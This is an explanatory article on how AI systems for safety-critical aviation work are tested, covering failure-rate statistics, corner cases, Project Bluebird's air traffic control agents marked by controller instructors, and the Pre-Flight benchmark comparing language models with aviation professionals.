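# Testing AI in Safety-Critical Work: Expert Baselines, Corner Cases and Representative Test Sets

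## What expert baselines and corner-case tests are for

Work is safety-critical if a mistake can kill people. Examples include keeping aircraft apart, landing them, driving a car and reading a scan for signs of cancer. Developers now build AI systems for parts of all these tasks. Before anyone relies on such a system, its testers usually want to know whether it performs as well as qualified people and how it behaves in rare conditions. Both answers depend heavily on the material they test it with.

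Suppose developers test a camera system that finds the runway as an aircraft descends to land. On 10,000 images recorded during landings, it marks the runway correctly in 9,900, a score of 99%. The 100 misses may be isolated images, in which case software that tracks the runway from image to image can bridge each gap. Or they may all come from two or three descents into low sun over a wet runway, in which case the system works almost everywhere but fails for the whole approach in that weather. The score doesn't distinguish these cases. It also doesn't show how a pilot would have done on those 100 images, whether the system found no runway or marked a taxiway instead, or how often low sun and wet tarmac coincide at the airports where the system will be used.

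### The vocabulary of testing

The *operational design domain* (ODD) of a system is the stated set of conditions in which it is meant to work. For the runway detector, that might be paved runways, by day, with visibility above a set minimum. *Representativeness* is the degree to which test data follow the distribution of conditions met in use. If 3% of landings happen in rain, about 3% of the test landings should too. *Completeness* is the degree to which the data cover every part of the ODD, however rare. A *corner case* is a rare condition, often a combination of individually ordinary factors, in which a system may fail. For example, pilots meet low sun and a wet runway together much less often than they meet either alone. *Stress testing* means deliberately seeking or constructing such conditions instead of sampling ordinary ones. A *held-out test set* is test data that neither the system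 nor its developers saw during development. Without one, a high score may reflect familiarity with the questions.

An *expert baseline* is the measured performance of qualified people on the same task. An *incumbent baseline* is the measured performance of the system already in service, which becomes the standard for its replacement. Some tasks, such as a controller's handling of traffic, have no answer key, so experts have to mark them. *Inter-rater reliability* is how closely independent assessors agree when they mark the same performance. In collision avoidance, a *near mid-air collision* (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. An *encounter model* is a statistical model, fitted to recorded flights, that generates realistic close encounters between aircraft so that engineers can simulate far more of them than they could observe.

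### Three standards

Testers can hold a system to an expert baseline, an incumbent baseline or an absolute failure rate, and their choice limits what a good result can show.

An expert baseline is useful for work that people already do, but imperfectly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, gave robotic surgery as an example: human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot would often lower the risk. A favourable comparison supports the claim that the system did as well as these people, on these cases, under these conditions, which is a reasonable ground for giving it similar work. It is weak evidence about disasters, because qualified people seldom cause one and a test of practical length will probably record none for either the people or the system. Testers also can't look up the human rate. The US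 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in its guidance on the safety of airliner systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), does not consider it feasible at present to put probabilities on crew errors.

Using the existing system as the baseline avoids that problem, and also avoids having to agree on how safe is safe enough. Airliners carry TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and instructs them to climb or descend. TCAS is the baseline for a newer system, ACAS X. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, credit TCAS with a part in the safety gains of the past three decades, but report a high rate of nuisance alerts in dense traffic. A replacement can therefore aim to be as safe with fewer nuisance alerts. However, a system held only to this standard may be as risky as the one it replaces. Littlewood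 and Strigini also thought that the demand to make things no worse was often ambiguous. In their example, a new alarm may miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms, and its effect on safety then depends on how its operators respond. The comparison is easy only when the new device behaves almost exactly like the old one.

An absolute failure rate does not compare a system with whoever or whatever did the job before. The best-known one applies to catastrophic failure conditions in large aircraft, which would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under FAA guidance, each condition should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour or less. The figure goes back to Concorde in the 1960s, when the British Civil Aviation Authority estimated about one severe accident per million flight hours, guessed that aircraft systems caused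 a tenth of them, and so allowed 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. It then assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them.

The limit for one failure condition is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA warns that this is not an accident-rate goal, and that meeting it is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The limit is still strict. Katz and colleagues put the world's jet traffic at more than 75 million flight hours a year, so if every jet carried a system exactly at the limit, the failure would occur about once in 13 years. Meeting such a limit can justify putting a system into service when there is nothing to compare the system with, but it cannot show that the system is better than the people it replaces. Showing that a system meets the limit is the harder problem.

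### The rule of three

Suppose the runway detector faces n approaches, each independent of the others, with the same unknown probability p of failing on each. The chance that it gets through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes, so we can ask how large p could be before a clean record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and therefore

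p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure probability. This is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report a series of operations without a death, when n is above 30. For the detector, 300 approaches without a failure support a claim of at most 1% failures, and 3,000 support 0.1%.

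This bound assumes that the trials are independent. If the 10,000 images came from forty landings, they show only forty skies and at most forty runways, so for this purpose they are much closer to 40 trials than to 10,000. Forty trials without a failure give an upper bound of 7.5% on the failure rate, compared with 0.03% for 10,000.

For a system that runs continuously, we count hours instead of trials, and T hours without a failure put an upper limit of about 3/T per hour on the failure rate. The table applies this to the rates the FAA allows for its three most severe classes of failure.

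| Class of failure | Highest rate allowed, per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying without pause | All the world's jets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | a day and a half |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 5 months |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 40 years |

These are minimum figures. A single failure during the test raises the bound from 3/T to about 4.7/T, so the tester needs correspondingly more hours.

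### Why testing alone falls short

Two 1993 papers examined this difficulty and the apparent ways around it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) used a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that rate, a tester running one copy of the system would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

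Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating the improvement from fixing each bug as it appears, using data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight system that reads ten inputs a second needs a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the program would reach that level after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

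Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than it predicts. Butler and Finelli added that even a result consistent with independence would not have confirmed it, because experiments of feasible length are too short to rule out joint failures at the low rates that matter. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failures. A tester who inferred independence would then calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the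 true rate is about 10⁻⁷.

Littlewood and Strigini's Bayesian analysis shows that, for an observer with no prior opinion, the probability that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for a further t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give even odds of a thousand more. Stronger conclusions need strong prior beliefs. To claim a median life of a million hours after testing for a thousand, someone must essentially have believed the million-hour figure before the test.

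Such a belief might rest on the developer's record, but the same kind of reasoning limits how much that record can support. After n successful projects out of n, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes still leave one chance in twelve that the next project fails. Combining this record with a clean test gives more confidence than either alone, though not dramatically more.

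Computers have since become fast enough to simulate very long tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that this had moved the limits, but argued that the doubt then shifts to the simulator and to the software that judges the answers. They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed numerical limit. They argued that what a tester can show depends on the system and the evidence it allows.

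### The usual reply

Engineers and regulators largely accept the argument and answer that testing was never meant to provide all the evidence of safety. The FAA guidance acknowledges that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible or impractical. For such systems it uses development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. Designers must also assume that any single component will fail, however unlikely that is, and combine measures such as backups, separation between systems and warnings to the crew. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, proposed designing systems from the start so that formal proofs and simple reliability models remain tractable. For a trained neural network, the design evidence must also cover the training data, for which aviation regulators have begun to set specific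 requirements.

On paper, redundancy and monitoring greatly reduce the testing needed to support a low error rate. Suppose the runway detector reports a wrong position at most once in 10,000 approaches, and a separate monitor misses at most one in 1,000 of those errors. Together they let through at most one error in ten million approaches. By the rule of three, a tester could support the two figures with 30,000 error-free approaches and 3,000 planted errors, all caught, while testing the whole system directly would take 30 million approaches. However, *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying two cautious bounds gives a result more cautious than the stated 5% implies. For this reason, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being candid rather than conservative, by stating all the available prior information openly and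 carrying the full range of uncertainty through the calculation.

A more serious objection is that the multiplication assumes independence. Littlewood and Strigini observed that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. If the monitor is a second camera, low sun blinds both. Glare doesn't affect a monitor that relies on satellite positioning, but an error in its record of the runway's location could still make it fail. The reply is therefore strongest where the safeguards are simple and work on different principles, and even there somebody has to argue for their independence on grounds other than test results. Littlewood and Strigini made the related point in 2011 that good development practice is evidence that a system may be entirely free of faults, but does not translate into any particular failure rate.

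### Representative or complete

Two reasonable aims conflict when a tester chooses test cases. Suppose low sun over a wet runway occurs in one approach in 10,000. The detector fails in one in five of those approaches and in one in 100,000 of all others. Its true failure rate is then about 3 in 100,000, and two thirds of the failures come from this corner case.

A tester who draws a representative sample of 5,000 approaches from ordinary traffic will probably get none with low sun over a wet runway, and has an 86% chance of seeing no failures. A test with no failures supports an upper bound of 0.06% on the failure rate. That bound is correct, but it is twenty times the actual rate, and the test doesn't reveal the weakness in low sun over wet runways. A second tester builds a set of 1,000 approaches, half of them into low sun over wet runways, and sees about a hundred failures. This test reveals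 the weakness, but its 10% failure rate is more than 3,000 times the rate in service.

Testers can correct for this by reweighting, which means multiplying the failure rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs in use, then adding up the results. Importance sampling, which engineers use in collision avoidance, is a systematic form of this correction. Reweighting cannot supply evidence that the stress test never gathered. The second tester ran only 500 ordinary approaches. None failed, which supports an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate in ordinary conditions, and since almost every flight is ordinary, the overall bound is also 0.6%.

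Conditions also have to appear in the test set as often as they do in use. If low sun and wet tarmac coincide ten times as often at the airports where the detector is used, its overall failure rate rises sevenfold, even though the detector hasn't changed. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini insisted that test cases be statistically representative of use. They also noted that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

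A condition that nobody thought to list gets a weight of zero, and a full list is impractical. Even a modest description of a runway approach, with ten factors at five levels each, gives nearly ten million combinations. According to Littlewood and Strigini, software tends to fail on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under a single stress that a tester could increase. They therefore valued stress testing much more for debugging than for measuring dependability.

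Expert baselines have the same limitation. A tester can learn whether pilots or the detector do better in low sun by testing both on the same hundred approaches, without knowing how common such approaches are. But the detector may do better than the pilots in haze and worse in glare, so whether it would reduce accidents overall depends on how often each condition occurs.

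## Air traffic control agents marked by controller instructors

An air traffic controller is responsible for a block of airspace, or sector. Aircraft must enter and leave the sector at agreed heights, and in between the controller radios the pilots instructions, known as clearances, to turn, climb, descend or change speed. NATS, the company that controls most UK airspace, teaches its trainees to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If two aircraft are closer than both limits, controllers call it a loss of separation, which is much less serious than a near mid-air collision.

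Software already predicts flight paths and flags possible conflicts, but people choose the clearances. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report that no system in use automates that choice, despite five decades of research. They attribute this partly to academics, who often simplified the task to suit their algorithms.

Their own test came out of Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute (a research institute for AI and data science in London) and the University of Exeter. NATS employs instructors to mark how controllers handle traffic, so the project adapted NATS's first course for trainee controllers into an exam called Machine Basic Training. The exam tests *agents*, which are programs that watch simulated traffic and issue clearances on their own.

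### From trainee course to software exam

The Basic course lasts five months. Besides classroom work, trainees do about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector, Medway, which the college designed to contain the usual difficulties of en route airspace. The trainee watches a radar screen, notes clearances on paper strips and talks to a "pseudo-pilot", a person who plays all the pilots. Instructors mark six competencies:

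- *Safety*: keeping aircraft apart, by a method that keeps them apart even if the controller issues no further instructions.
- *Controlling*: choosing suitable turns, climbs and descents, and allowing for what each aircraft can do.
- *Planning*: foreseeing how the traffic will develop.
- *Coordination*: agreeing with neighbouring sectors how aircraft will cross the boundary, and keeping to the agreement.
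- *Communication*: using the radio correctly and efficiently.
- *Human factors*: attitude to training, resilience after mistakes and similar qualities.

UK regulations set what the course must teach. NATS breaks these requirements into objectives, 39 of which it assesses through practical exercises. In 15 workshops over a year, the researchers went through them with working controllers and instructors and decided which to apply to software. They kept most of the first four competencies and left out communication and human factors. An agent sends its clearances as data, so no pilot can mishear one, and it can send several at once, which nobody can do on a shared radio frequency. Exit heights are fixed in advance, so the agent doesn't negotiate with neighbouring sectors. The researchers can also switch off the simulated wind for an agent that can't handle it.

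The exercises run in BluebirdDT, the project's *digital twin*, a detailed computer model of UK airspace. Developers could use the practice exercises as often as they liked and ask instructors to comment on the results. The exam exercises, which the college calls summative, served as a held-out test set. Trainees don't see them beforehand either.

Each agent took three thirty-minute exam runs. An instructor watched each run, wrote a report and marked every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. "Mostly" allows minor errors, while "partly" means significant errors and cause for concern. A certified assessor then read the three reports and graded each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must get a satisfactory grade in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark. Assessors usually forgive a small isolated slip, but a candidate can fail for repeating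 a flaw in technique, and the college expects most of its students' marks to be "fully".

This is a pass standard, not quite an expert baseline. Carvell and colleagues' results show how far the agents fell short of the college's requirements, but they report no marks for trainees or qualified controllers on the same exercises, so the agents can't be compared with people.

### Hawk and Falcon

The project entered two prototypes. *Hawk* follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts, training materials and instructors' comments on practice runs. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another is meant to shorten routes and reduce the time aircraft spend below their cruising height. *Falcon* treats the task as optimisation. It describes each aircraft's path as a series of points, each with a height. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varies these paths and favours those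 that score best for safety and efficiency.

| Agent and round | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

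Falcon earned its one satisfactory grade largely because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint, so the algorithm searched for paths that met them. Hawk got better individual marks for controlling than Falcon. Carvell and colleagues attribute this to Hawk's rules, whose techniques the instructors recognised.

In January, three of the aircraft under Hawk's control failed to reach their exit heights, and one missed by so much that it affected two other sectors. The assessor also noted that Hawk made short-term plans and did not always consider the wider traffic. Its developers changed Hawk's rules to give more weight to exit heights, identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft left at the agreed height, and the assessor found a consistent method of planning. The evidence for better coordination is stronger than the evidence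 for better planning, because anyone can count missed exits.

The August exam may no longer have been fully held out. In their check of the simulator, Carvell and colleagues refer to three summative exercises used to assess the agents, which suggests that Hawk took the same three twice. If so, its developers had read detailed reports of its mistakes on them before the August exam. Spotting conflicts earlier should help on any exercise, but measuring how much of the improvement carries over would require new ones.

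### Safe outcomes and unsafe clearances

The safety grades are the most instructive part of the trial. Falcon's assessor recorded no loss of separation in any exercise, but found several situations in which safety "was not ensured". The comments on Hawk are similar: separation was maintained throughout, but the assessor counted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. (Carvell and colleagues don't specify which of Hawk's two rounds these comments refer to.)

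To ensure separation, a controller must issue clearances that keep aircraft apart whatever the wind and however slowly pilots respond. Suppose aircraft A is cruising at 25,000 feet. Aircraft B, 65 nautical miles away at 30,000 feet, is flying towards it along the same track and needs to descend to 20,000. Each covers 7.5 miles a minute, so the gap will shrink to 5 miles in four minutes, and by then B must be at 24,000 feet or lower.

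An agent expects aircraft B to descend at 2,000 feet a minute and clears it straight down to 20,000 feet. B passes 24,000 feet after three minutes, while aircraft A is still 20 miles away. The aircraft never lose separation, so a program that only checks distances would record a perfect result.

Now suppose that B's crew start down 30 seconds late and descend at 1,500 feet a minute. After four minutes B has reached only 24,750 feet, 250 feet below A and 5 miles in front of it, and the aircraft have lost separation. When they pass twenty seconds later, the vertical gap is 750 feet. The agent could notice the slow descent and turn one of the aircraft away, but then their safety depends on another instruction reaching the crew in time.

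Errors of this size are common. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with a week of real traffic. For descending Boeing 737-800s, a standard industry model's predicted rate of descent was off by an average of 1,009 feet a minute. The project's own model, which learns from recorded flights, was still off by 566 feet a minute.

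The fail-safe method is to clear B first to 26,000 feet, and further down only after the aircraft have passed each other and are 5 miles apart again. However late or slowly B descends, it stays at least 1,000 feet above A. If the radio fails after the first clearance, B levels off at 26,000 feet and passes above A. This method requires an extra instruction and keeps B above its intended height for a few minutes. Hawk seems to have learned a similar method by August, when the assessor noted that it used safe initial levels until it had confirmed that further levels were safe.

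Counting losses of separation is an *outcome measure*, whereas the instructors judged the agents' method. Judging method can reveal much more in a short test. Suppose a clearance like the first one leads to a loss of separation one time in fifty, and an agent issues six of them in its three runs. The agent then has an 89% chance of finishing the exam without a loss, even though at that rate it would lose separation about once every twelve and a half hours. An instructor who recognises the fault has six chances to see it during the same exam.

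A later Bluebird agent, Mallard, runs this kind of check itself before committing to a plan. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how it simulates the next hour of traffic, then repeats the simulation with different winds and slow pilot responses. It also checks what would happen if every aircraft lost radio contact for 15 minutes. If any of these produces a conflict, Mallard tries another manoeuvre from a ranked list and simulates the whole sector again. If it finds no safe plan within three successive changes, it sends the aircraft to unoccupied heights and alerts a human controller, which the researchers count as a failure.

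Mallard's task is easier in that it works only in airspace with predefined parallel lanes and no severe weather. At the time of the paper, Kent and colleagues had tried it on a small subset of the exercises but not yet on the full exam. It resolved the conflicts in those exercises without creating new ones.

### How closely the instructors agreed

Instructors can judge the same method differently, so Carvell and colleagues also checked how closely the markers agreed. They replayed 19 runs of about half an hour each, some by trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors mark each run independently. They then calculated how similarly the instructors had ranked the runs.

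Their first measure, Spearman's rho, compares two markers at a time. With no tied ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of runs and d is the difference between the two ranks given to the same run. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones average 0. The instructors' mean rho was 0.59. To see what that looks like, suppose one instructor ranks five runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks the same runs 2, 3, 1, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 8, so rho is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. They agree on which three runs were best and which two were worst, but disagree on the order within each group.

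The second measure, Kendall's W, covers all the markers at once and runs from 0 to 1. The instructors' W was 0.64. This adds little to the first figure because, again ignoring ties, if m markers rank every run, the mean rho equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which gives 0.58 for seven markers and a W of 0.64. By the same formula, seven people ranking at random would average a W of about 0.14, so a W of 0.64 makes the agreement look a little stronger than it is.

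Carvell and colleagues shuffled the instructors' scores many times to test whether chance could explain the agreement between them. The real values lay well outside the range that shuffling produced. This rules out random marking, but an exam should meet a higher standard than that. The researchers call the agreement strong because individual scores seldom strayed far from the most common one. From the rank correlations alone, I would call it moderate. It is good enough to tell a poor run from a good one, but it gives only weak support for fine distinctions between similar agents.

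Rank correlations also don't account for how severely each instructor marks. An instructor who marks every run one grade lower than a colleague still ranks the runs identically, although the difference could decide whether a candidate passes. The researchers calculated intraclass correlations as well, including a version that penalises such differences. They report similar results but don't give the values. They didn't measure how often two assessors would reach the same final verdict from the same three reports.

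The most useful result for testing AI is that the instructors marked agents about as consistently as they marked trainees. The agents' behaviour evidently wasn't so strange that the instructors had to guess at the marks. They could still share a bias against the agents, which their agreement would not reveal.

### Whether the simulator reproduced the exercises

College staff design the conflicts in each exercise by hand. If aircraft climb faster in the digital twin than in the college's simulator, a conflict may disappear or a new one may arise, and the agent then takes a different test from the trainees. To check for this, the researchers replayed trainees' clearances from the college simulator at the same times in the twin and compared the flight paths.

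Instructors suggested tolerances of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, half the separation standard, because differences within these limits were unlikely to change the conflicts. Across 46 trainee runs of the three summative exercises, average errors ranged from 0.17 to 0.26 miles horizontally and from 10 to 37 feet vertically. All the aircraft in the first exercise were within tolerance, as were 97.9% in the second and 92.1% in the third. The researchers checked each exception to make sure it had not added or removed a conflict. Pepper and colleagues found average errors well within the same limits for all 31 practice exercises.

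This is good evidence that the agents faced the intended problems. The evidence is weaker for Falcon than for Hawk, because the comparison used trainees' clearances and Falcon tends to choose paths that trainees wouldn't. The check also left out aircraft given types of clearance that the agents don't use.

For real sectors, the twin uses a probabilistic model that varies climb rates, descent rates and speeds as they vary in recorded flights. The college exercises instead use a separate predictor tuned to copy the college's simulator, and Carvell and colleagues leave exercises built around the probabilistic model to future work. Aircraft in the exam therefore probably behaved more predictably than real ones, which is another reason a clean separation record was weak evidence. The instructors had to account for uncertainty themselves by imagining the effects of a slower descent or a late response.

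The project is also building a wider argument for relying on the twin. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out the evidence needed to show that the twin is accurate enough for its intended uses, which include Basic training. NATS already uses technology from the twin to assess people who apply to become controllers.

### Three half-hour runs

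Each agent's exam lasted an hour and a half. By the rule of three, an agent with no loss of separation in that time could still have a true rate of up to two losses an hour. The exam wasn't meant to show that an agent meets the failure rates regulators set for critical aircraft systems, and it is far too short to do so.

The instructors' judgement makes up for some of this, because faulty technique appears far more often than its consequences do. But they can only judge the technique that the exercises call for. An agent might handle every crossing and overtaking conflict correctly and still do something absurd when an aircraft loses cabin pressure or enters the sector without permission. A trainee who makes sound decisions for ninety minutes has shown some general understanding, which examiners can reasonably expect to carry over to other situations. That inference is much less safe for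 a set of rules or an optimiser, since a gap in the rules may go unnoticed until a situation arises that they don't cover.

More exams would help, but marking them takes a lot of instructors' time. The agreement study alone required at least 133 markings, or about 66 hours of watching. Simulation is much faster. According to Pepper and colleagues, the twin can run a single sector at about fifty times normal speed, so it could simulate a month of traffic in under 15 hours. It can also generate as many scenarios as a tester wants, with different traffic densities, conflicts and weather. For now, though, someone has to set up emergencies such as radio failures and cabin decompressions by hand. Pepper and colleagues agree that a comprehensive safety evaluation would include these emergencies, and they plan to generate them automatically.

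Carvell and colleagues don't think such simulations could replace the instructors, because good controlling is hard to reduce to numbers. They intend to develop numerical measures and refine them using the instructors' feedback. If that works, a program could check thousands of simulated hours for clearances that fail to ensure separation, and instructors could concentrate on the doubtful ones. The measures would reproduce any mistakes the instructors share, but they would allow a search for rare failures of method, which neither the exam nor a count of lost separations can do well.

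### Unfamiliar solutions

Hawk's advantage in controlling raises the question of whether the exam rewards good control or resemblance to a NATS-trained controller. Carvell and colleagues write that Falcon tends to choose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable techniques the college teaches. Such paths may be safe even if they are unorthodox.

Instructors still have good reason to mark an agent down for unfamiliar behaviour, because anyone who has to supervise it or take over from it needs to see quickly what it is doing. Kent and colleagues add that optimisers often produce routes that look erratic to controllers and are hard to express in standard radio phrases. Carvell and colleagues want people and machines to work together eventually, and for that the agent needs to act in ways controllers find familiar.

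The case is weaker for software that would work alone and send its clearances as data. Some of what the college teaches presumably allows for the limits of human attention, and a program that rechecks every aircraft every few seconds may need less of that teaching. This doesn't excuse the agents' safety grades, because fail-safe clearances guard against slow descents, changes in the wind and failed radios, which are no less likely when a computer is in charge.

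The twin could help show how far a low mark reflects danger rather than style. Researchers could replay each clearance that the instructors criticised thousands of times with the probabilistic model, varying the wind, the pilot's delay and the rate of descent. Clearances marked down for safety should lead to lost separation more often than those the instructors accepted. If some of the marked-down clearances never do, the instructors may have been reacting to unfamiliarity. Carvell and colleagues report no such comparison, although the tools for it largely exist.

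### From the classroom to live traffic

Even if Hawk had fully passed, it would have completed only the first stage of training. According to Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers*, training a controller takes three years, of which the Basic course takes five months. London's en route airspace has 32 sectors, which staff combine and divide as traffic changes, and controllers there negotiate with their neighbours and deal with whatever pilots report. The exam left out most of this work, as well as spoken radio, which is how a controller usually hears that something has gone wrong.

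Carvell and colleagues say the course covers the fundamentals, not full operational control. Pepper and colleagues have in mind agents that stand in for controllers in simulations of new routes and procedures, where a mistake would harm nobody. They cite the exam as evidence that current agents are "already nearing" the proficiency of human controllers in routine scenarios, but the exam doesn't show this. The better agent was unsatisfactory in safety by the standard of a trainee's first simulator exams, and the researchers report no comparison with qualified controllers.

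The project has planned a trial for 2026, which Karp and Iannotta described in the magazine *Aerospace America* before Easter 2025. An agent would receive live traffic data and direct simulated copies of the aircraft, while controllers at Swanwick, NATS's centre in Hampshire, directed the real ones. The researchers would then compare the agent with the controllers. That would provide an expert baseline on real traffic, which the Medway exam lacks. The comparison would still depend on the twin, because once the agent issues a different clearance from the controller, its simulated aircraft diverge from the real ones and only the model can simulate what happens next.

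In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, an agent controlled a sector between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the airspace above it and commented on the agent's work. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", but Karp and Iannotta report no marks. As of early October 2026, NATS and its partners seem to have published no results from the live trial or from any third round of the exam. *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (NATS, March 2026) announces two prizes for the project but contains no new test results.

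The FAA has chosen a more limited use of AI. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) describes an $875 million tool that recommends routes and schedules to the managers who plan air traffic flow across the United States. The first pilot project will cover three airports around Washington, where a local congressman has objected to his constituents being used as "guinea pigs". The head of the company building the tool replied that a traffic manager decides whether to accept each recommendation, and that controllers will still keep the aircraft apart.

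## Language models compared with pilots and other aviation professionals

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers increasingly propose them for aviation work such as drafting documents, preparing training material and answering customers. Language models are easier to test than Project Bluebird's agents because a computer can mark hundreds of multiple-choice answers in minutes. Testing people on the same questions takes much longer, and the human side of the comparison is often weak.

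In *Pre-Flight* (July 2026), Brooker and Hughes compared 44 language models with aviation professionals on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. The best model answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, and the professionals about 95%. Brooker and Hughes conclude that models remain well below expert reliability. They may be right, but the 95% comes from an informal quiz at a conference, which is too little evidence to support that conclusion.

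### The Pre-Flight questions

Brooker, who works at the London software company Airside Labs, wrote the 300 questions with a small group of people experienced in air traffic management, ground operations and commercial flying. About half (152) concern ground operations at international airports. Another 85 cover the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, and 51 cover US regulations. The remaining 12 are trivia and complex scenarios. Each question has four or five options and one correct answer. Brooker and Hughes checked answers against the source documents, and another specialist reviewed some but not all of them.

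The *Pre-Flight* page of Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, includes a sample question about clearing snow from four aircraft stands. It is 07:45. The crew can clear only one stand at a time, each takes 20 minutes, and the work must fit between one aircraft's departure and the next one's arrival. Stand C is empty, but an aircraft is due there at 08:15. The correct order is C, A, B, D. Only one of the three schedules among the options starts with C, so a candidate who notices the 08:15 arrival hardly needs to work out the rest, whereas someone running the airport would have to produce the whole schedule.

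Each model took the test once, with the software's standard instructions and no reference material. These were the leading scores on 29 June 2026:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.7% |
| GPT-5 | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0% |
| Qwen3.5 122B (compressed version) | 77.3% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the first 13 models in March 2025, with 74.7%. Brooker and Hughes add new models as they come out, but a search in early October 2026 found no results later than the June list.

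Small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another. A score on 300 questions has a margin of error of about four points either way, and each model was run only once, so the results don't show how much its answers vary between runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 both scored lower than the older GPT-5, which may be partly due to chance.

Some of the models' apparent mistakes are errors in the answer key. Brooker and Hughes checked the questions that models failed most often, found two with the wrong answer recorded, and corrected them. They suspect a few more are wrong, mostly on US regulations, but these errors can't account for much of the gap. All 31 models tested on the current version failed the same nine questions, and even if all nine recorded answers were wrong, correcting them would raise GPT-5.5's score by only three points.

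One of the nine questions is about the safety cones that ground staff put around a parked aircraft. The source manual requires a cone under the tail on arrival. Almost every model chose a cone at each wingtip, which is common practice. Experienced staff might well give that answer too, but the only way to find out is to ask them.

### A quiz at an exhibition stand

The professionals took their quiz at a company's stand at Airspace World 2025, an air traffic management trade show. Brooker and Hughes don't report how many took part, what their jobs were, or which questions they answered. They do say the participants were few, chose to take part, and answered only some of the questions, in uncontrolled conditions. They call the 95% indicative, not a validated baseline, but still measure every model against it.

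The following numbers are an illustration, not the actual quiz results. Suppose one professional answers 20 questions and gets 19 right, a score of 95%. To find what this tells us about her accuracy on questions of this kind, we look for the lowest and highest accuracies that could plausibly have produced the score. If her true accuracy is p, her chance of getting at least 19 right is

p²⁰ + 20p¹⁹(1 − p)

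Her chance of getting at least 19 of the 20 questions right is 2.5% when p is about 0.75, which gives the lower limit. Her chance of getting 19 or fewer right is 1 − p²⁰, which is 2.5% when p is about 0.999, and this gives the upper limit. The 95% interval for her accuracy is therefore roughly 75% to 99.9%. GPT-5.5's score of 82.7% is well inside that interval, so 20 questions are too few to show whether she is more accurate than the model. Someone as accurate as GPT-5.5 would get at least 19 out of 20 about one time in nine.

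If she instead answered all 300 questions and got 285 right, her interval would be about 92% to 97%. GPT-5.5's is about 78% to 87%, so we could be confident that she was more accurate.

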